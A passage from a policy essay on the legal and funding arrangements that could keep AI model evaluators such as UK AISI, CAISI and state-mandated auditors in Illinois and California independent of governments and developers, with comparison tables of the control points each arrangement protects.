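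Joint exercises meet some of these conditions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two institutes' joint test of a newer Moonshot model in July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved on about 20 of 41 tasks.

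The joint assessment came out a week after Kimi K3's release, before Moonshot had published the model's weights. The institutes had to limit their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They disclosed these limits and called the results preliminary.

CAISI and UK AISI published one set of results under both names, so readers wouldn't know if they had disagreed about a score or how to describe it. The same is true of their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. A joint report is probably harder for one government to slant, since the other would have to go along with it, but it doesn't let outsiders compare the two institutes' judgement. The wider network's joint exercise in 2025 was useful groundwork, but it aimed to improve methods for testing agents rather than to compare the institutes' judgement.

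For open-weight models, a fair test could begin now, because nobody needs the developer's permission. For example, CAISI could let UK AISI or Epoch AI run PortBench in confidence and see whether V4 Pro still falls so far behind. Unreleased American models would be harder, because the developer would have to give two evaluators equal access, and the American government might object if they came from different countries.

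## Which legal and funding arrangements would protect an AI evaluator?

A second test can expose a slanted result only after someone publishes the first, and an unreleased model may never get a second test. Legislators can act earlier by changing who controls an evaluator's leadership, money and reports. But no single arrangement covers all seven control points, and one of the oldest protections for public bodies is now largely unavailable in the United States.

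### A founding statute

Neither UK AISI nor the US centre has a founding statute. If a statute set out an evaluator's duties, a minister would need the legislature's approval to drop any of them. This would mainly protect the choice of what to test. It would also protect access to models if the statute let the evaluator demand them, as the EU's AI Act does.

In 2024, a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Either bill would have written the American institute into law, but Congress passed neither. Both would have kept the institute inside NIST and its testing voluntary. They would have made the institute harder to close, but officials could still have replaced its director or withheld a report.

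A detailed statute can also go out of date. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots, with little about agents that break into other companies' computers. Legislators can avoid this by setting the task and leaving the method to the evaluator, as Parliament did with the OBR. For example, they could require tests of the most capable models and let the evaluator decide which dangers to look for.

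### Fixed terms and Trump v. Slaughter

Legislators often protect the head of a public body with a fixed term, during which the government can dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In the United States this protection lost most of its force on 29 June 2026.

In March 2025, Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed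 it.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use this power act on his behalf. Roberts concluded that the president must therefore be able to remove them, so that voters can hold the president responsible for what they do. The dissenters objected that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

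The ruling applies to bodies that exercise executive power. The Court didn't fully define the term, but it includes issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them on behalf of the United States. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against the government's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority put the Federal Reserve among the bodies that don't exercise executive power.

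An AI evaluator that only tests models and publishes the results arguably belongs in that group too. When giving an example of offices that may lack executive power, the Court cited a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) about bodies that investigate and inform. But an evaluator that could fine a developer for refusing access would almost certainly be executive. So the more power American legislators give an evaluator to demand models, the less they can protect its head from the president. The National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence but can't regulate anyone, is somewhere in between.

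A junior director may be easier to protect than a senior one. *Slaughter* didn't settle whether Congress can restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who answer to a more senior official below the president. The Court had twice allowed such restrictions for some inferior officers appointed by a department head. If Congress gave the US centre's director a five-year term and let the commerce secretary make the appointment, the fixed term might survive a legal challenge. But the law firm Jones Day (2026) warns that *Slaughter* could be used to argue against these protections too.

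The Congressional Research Service describes other ways for Congress to limit presidential influence. Congress could require a minimum number of board members to be present before an agency acts, or a majority large enough that someone from the minority party has to agree. These rules suit a regulator better than an evaluator, because they make it harder to act, and an evaluator acts mainly by publishing. A president could stop the body from publishing by dismissing enough members, without appointing anyone. To prevent this, Congress would have to let staff release finished reports even when too few members remained for the board to meet.

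### Placement under the legislature

Congress could put the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. An AI evaluator with the same status could choose its tests and publish its results without the executive branch's approval.

A congressional evaluator couldn't punish a developer, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give the job of executing the law to an official whom Congress can remove. The evaluator would have to rely on voluntary access, or ask a committee to subpoena what it needed. It would also depend on Congress for money. The Office of Technology Assessment had advised Congress on science for more than two decades when a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995.

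Some AI tests also require secret information that the intelligence agencies might not want to share with Congress. This is a practical obstacle, but GAO already has staff with security clearances who review classified weapons programmes.

Britain doesn't have the American constitutional problem, so Parliament could put UK AISI at arm's length from the government, with a fixed term for its head and a veto for the Commons science committee over the appointment. A later Parliament could repeal these protections, but ministers would have to defend the change in public.

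### A budget that doesn't depend on one person

Legislators can also fund an evaluator outside the annual budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't need any for the next quarter.

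Automatic funding would prevent officials from cutting an evaluator's budget to punish it for a report, but the money would keep coming even if the evaluator wasted it. A five-year budget seems a reasonable compromise because the legislature could still cut funding eventually, but officials couldn't easily do so in retaliation for a recent report.

### A duty to publish and a regulator of methods

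A duty to publish protects the clearance and timing of an evaluator's findings, and it doesn't depend on who runs the evaluator. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for agencies, so such a duty should survive *Slaughter*.

Before testing any models, the evaluator would publish a list of them with a date for each report. On that date it would have to release the report or explain why not. A security exemption could cover working exploits, test questions and dangerous biological details, but never the overall result or the limits on the evaluator's access. Someone other than the responsible minister, such as a panel of experts with security clearances, would have to approve each cut, and the approval would expire unless renewed.

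Developers might respond by refusing to share unreleased models. This is a serious problem for UK AISI, which can't compel them to. The evaluator could reduce this risk by keeping a model's name off the public list until release and, in the meantime, giving a parliamentary committee a confidential list that includes it. If the company never released the model, the report could come out a year after the test. The evaluator could also name developers that refuse to take part, so that refusing would at least have a consequence.

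An evaluator can publish on time and still run poor tests. Official statistics have codes of practice that cover quality, and Britain also has a regulator that checks compliance. A similar regulator for AI could examine an evaluator's private test questions and logs, repeat a sample of its tests, and report whether its conclusions follow from its results. This would protect test design and interpretation, but the regulator couldn't obtain a model that the developer had withheld.

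AI testing has few settled methods, and a regulator could entrench a bad one. At first, it would be safer to regulate the process, for example by checking whether the evaluator fixed its scoring rule before seeing the results and disclosed failed runs. Staffing would remain difficult because the regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the bodies it checks.

### What Illinois and California have passed

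American states have gone further than Congress with private auditors. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors that September. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

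| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | Whoever wants the audit | Whoever wants the audit, from the state register |
| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| Who disciplines the auditor? | Nobody under the Act | A state agency, which can suspend or end the designation | A state agency, which can remove the auditor from the register |
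| Who publishes the audit report? | The developer, with redactions | No duty to publish it | No duty to publish it |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold for training computation. Unlike the White House Accord, the law is enforceable. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

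Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the Act's other requirements. The Act sets the topics the framework must cover but not how safe a model has to be, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The copy it must send the state is also redacted. The developer must keep the unredacted report for at least five years, so investigators might be able to obtain it later.

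The state must also publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see which companies should have an audit report, and a missing report will look suspicious. But the 30 days start only when the developer receives the report, and the Act gives the auditor no deadline. A developer could delay publication by asking for another draft, as British departments can with their research.

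A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a misleading report, although ordinary fraud law might apply.

SB 813 is much weaker than its early drafts. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose status as "independent verification organizations". Qualifying auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. They must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding.

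CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if these organisations had certified its model. Anyone suing over harm from the model would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and in the final version an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. Developers now have less reason to buy an audit and less reason to look for an auditor who will certify anything.

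From 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered firms from auditing compliance with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists its independence rules. Auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. A firm can't assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company within the past year. Reasonable pay from the company doesn't count as a conflict of interest. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start as soon as the audit ends.

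Registered auditors must, usefully, describe any important gaps in their access, but the description goes in a report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The state investigates when it receives a complaint, and a company has no reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient. A whistleblower inside the audit firm might complain, and the law forbids the firm from retaliating.

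### Accreditation and oversight boards

An accreditation body decides who is fit to audit. It can reject firms with poor security or no relevant expertise, which gives test design some protection. But initial accreditation doesn't reveal whether a firm later does poor work or softens its conclusions to keep a client.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its objection has merit because a register could make a poor auditor look respectable. Accreditors can still check security, conflicts of interest and record-keeping while researchers debate which tests are best. An agency could use its power to suspend auditors against a firm that embarrassed the government, so auditors need a right to contest the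 decision. AB 1405 gives them that right before removal from the register.

An oversight board can inspect auditors' files and check their work, as the PCAOB does for audits of company accounts. This helps protect test design and interpretation even when the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An AI oversight board would also need access to the developer's confidential records, or it would have to trust the auditor's summary of them.

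An American board with this much power would have limited protection from politics. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss PCAOB members at will, and *Slaughter* implies that the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners. One answer is to require the board to inspect on a fixed schedule and publish its findings, so that new members can't quietly abandon either practice.

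Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers have to belong to it and pay its fees. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

Under this arrangement, an AI body could require developers to share their models with its testers as a condition of membership. That would protect the testers' access, as long as the law stopped non-members from releasing frontier models. The body could pay industry salaries and update its rules faster than a legislature could. The arrangement would also give developers, including Google, a large say in how strict the tests were.

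FINRA's history gives some reason to worry, because Bernard Madoff ran one of the largest frauds ever while FINRA and its predecessor supervised his brokerage. He had also once sat on the predecessor's board. FINRA said in its defence that the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which it had no authority to inspect. An AI body could reduce the danger by giving outsiders a majority on its board and letting a public agency reject its rules. But if the agency is American, its leaders will probably answer to the president.

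### Levies and neutral assignment

With a levy, a company no longer controls its auditor's pay. In the proposal published by Tech Policy Press, leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest companies. Even $10 million is about as much as the US centre's annual budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and no assessor could stay with the same company indefinitely.

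This protects the auditor's budget from any one client, and because the fund assigns auditors, a developer can't hire a more lenient one. The developer would still control access and might still control publication. The formula could also undercharge a developer that rents its computing power, since it may have little capital spending however advanced its models are. Revenue or spending on computation would probably be a fairer basis.

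A voluntary fund with five or six big contributors would be vulnerable if one threatened to leave. A compulsory levy would solve this. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its Act, although that money goes to the state, not to auditors. Competitors that pool money to hire inspectors may also raise antitrust concerns, which is one reason the proposal puts an independent body in charge.

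The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) puts several of these ideas together. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that did the following:

1. Accredit auditors against minimum standards.
2. Collect fees from developers that opt in, and use them to support auditors, including new firms.
3. Assign an auditor to each audit, so that the developer doesn't choose.
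4. Oversee the audit firms.

The federation argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. This claim overlooks government testing, especially of open-weight models, but fairly describes most private audits. The federation also cites *Slaughter* as a reason to act. If presidents can control the agencies that would otherwise test models, private auditors could do the testing and the government could supervise them.

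This would put only some distance between the president and the results, because the president could probably dismiss the clearinghouse's head, and a replacement could withdraw a troublesome firm's accreditation or give it fewer audits. Congress could limit this by writing the assignment rule into law. A public random draw among qualified firms would leave officials little discretion over who gets each audit.

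Random assignment might send a developer an auditor who knows nothing about its systems. The clearinghouse could avoid this by drawing only from firms accredited for that kind of audit and letting the assigned firm stay for several years. A bigger weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out, unlike the factories in the Gujarat experiment. Congress could make participation compulsory, or the government could refuse to buy models from companies that don't take part.

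### Several evaluators for the same model

If two or three bodies with different funders test the same model, no minister or developer can suppress the result by controlling only one of them. An evaluator that softens its report also risks embarrassment if another publishes a harsher one.

Extra tests help much less if all the evaluators tend to miss the same problems. In the earlier worked example, restricted access left a 22.2% chance that a model with a favourable result was dangerous. A second favourable result would lower this to 16% if the two evaluators' errors were unrelated. If both missed the same dangerous models because the developer gave them the same limited access, the second result would hardly lower it at all. Giving evaluators different kinds of access, or letting them use different methods, is therefore better than repeating one test.

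Each extra evaluator also adds a security risk. If each had a 2% chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among five evaluators would be almost 10%. Extra evaluators also use more computing power and more of the developer's staff time, and may delay a release.

Most of these drawbacks come from deep access, which not every evaluator needs. One or two could examine the model's internal workings on the developer's premises while others sent it prompts from outside. The developer's government would still have a veto, like the one the White House reportedly tried to use against UK AISI.

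### Do insulated experts answer to nobody?

All these arrangements take power away from someone, who in a democracy may be an elected official. That was the U.S. Supreme Court's main objection to protected officials in *Slaughter*. The Court added that officials who are free of the president's control may end up serving Congress instead.

The argument is strong when officials can punish people or ban products. It is weaker when they can only publish a finding, because a minister who disagrees can dispute it, commission another test or allow the model's release anyway.

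An insulated evaluator can still abuse its position. It might exaggerate dangers to win a bigger budget, or keep testing for the risks its staff find most interesting. The legislature should be able to question its head, set broad priorities in public and review its budget every few years. Outside experts should be able to check its methods. These checks don't require letting a minister stop individual reports.

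An evaluator whose finding automatically takes a model off the market is making a political decision about how much risk the public should accept. It would better protect the evaluator's independence to have it report the risk and let an accountable regulator decide what to do, even though this is slower. In the United States, separating the two jobs would also strengthen the evaluator's claim that it has no executive power.

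### Which control points each arrangement protects

In this table, "yes" means the arrangement directly protects the control point. "Partly" means it stops some kinds of interference or makes them easier to notice.

| Arrangement | What to test | Access | Test design | Interpretation | Clearance | Timing | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Partly | Only with a right to demand models | No | No | No | No | Partly |
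| Fixed-term head | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Multi-year budget | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Placement under the legislature | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Duty to publish on a calendar | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator of methods | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Accreditation | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
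| Oversight board for auditors | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Self-regulator like FINRA | No | Only if membership is compulsory | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Compulsory industry levy | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Neutral assignment of auditors | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Several evaluators | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
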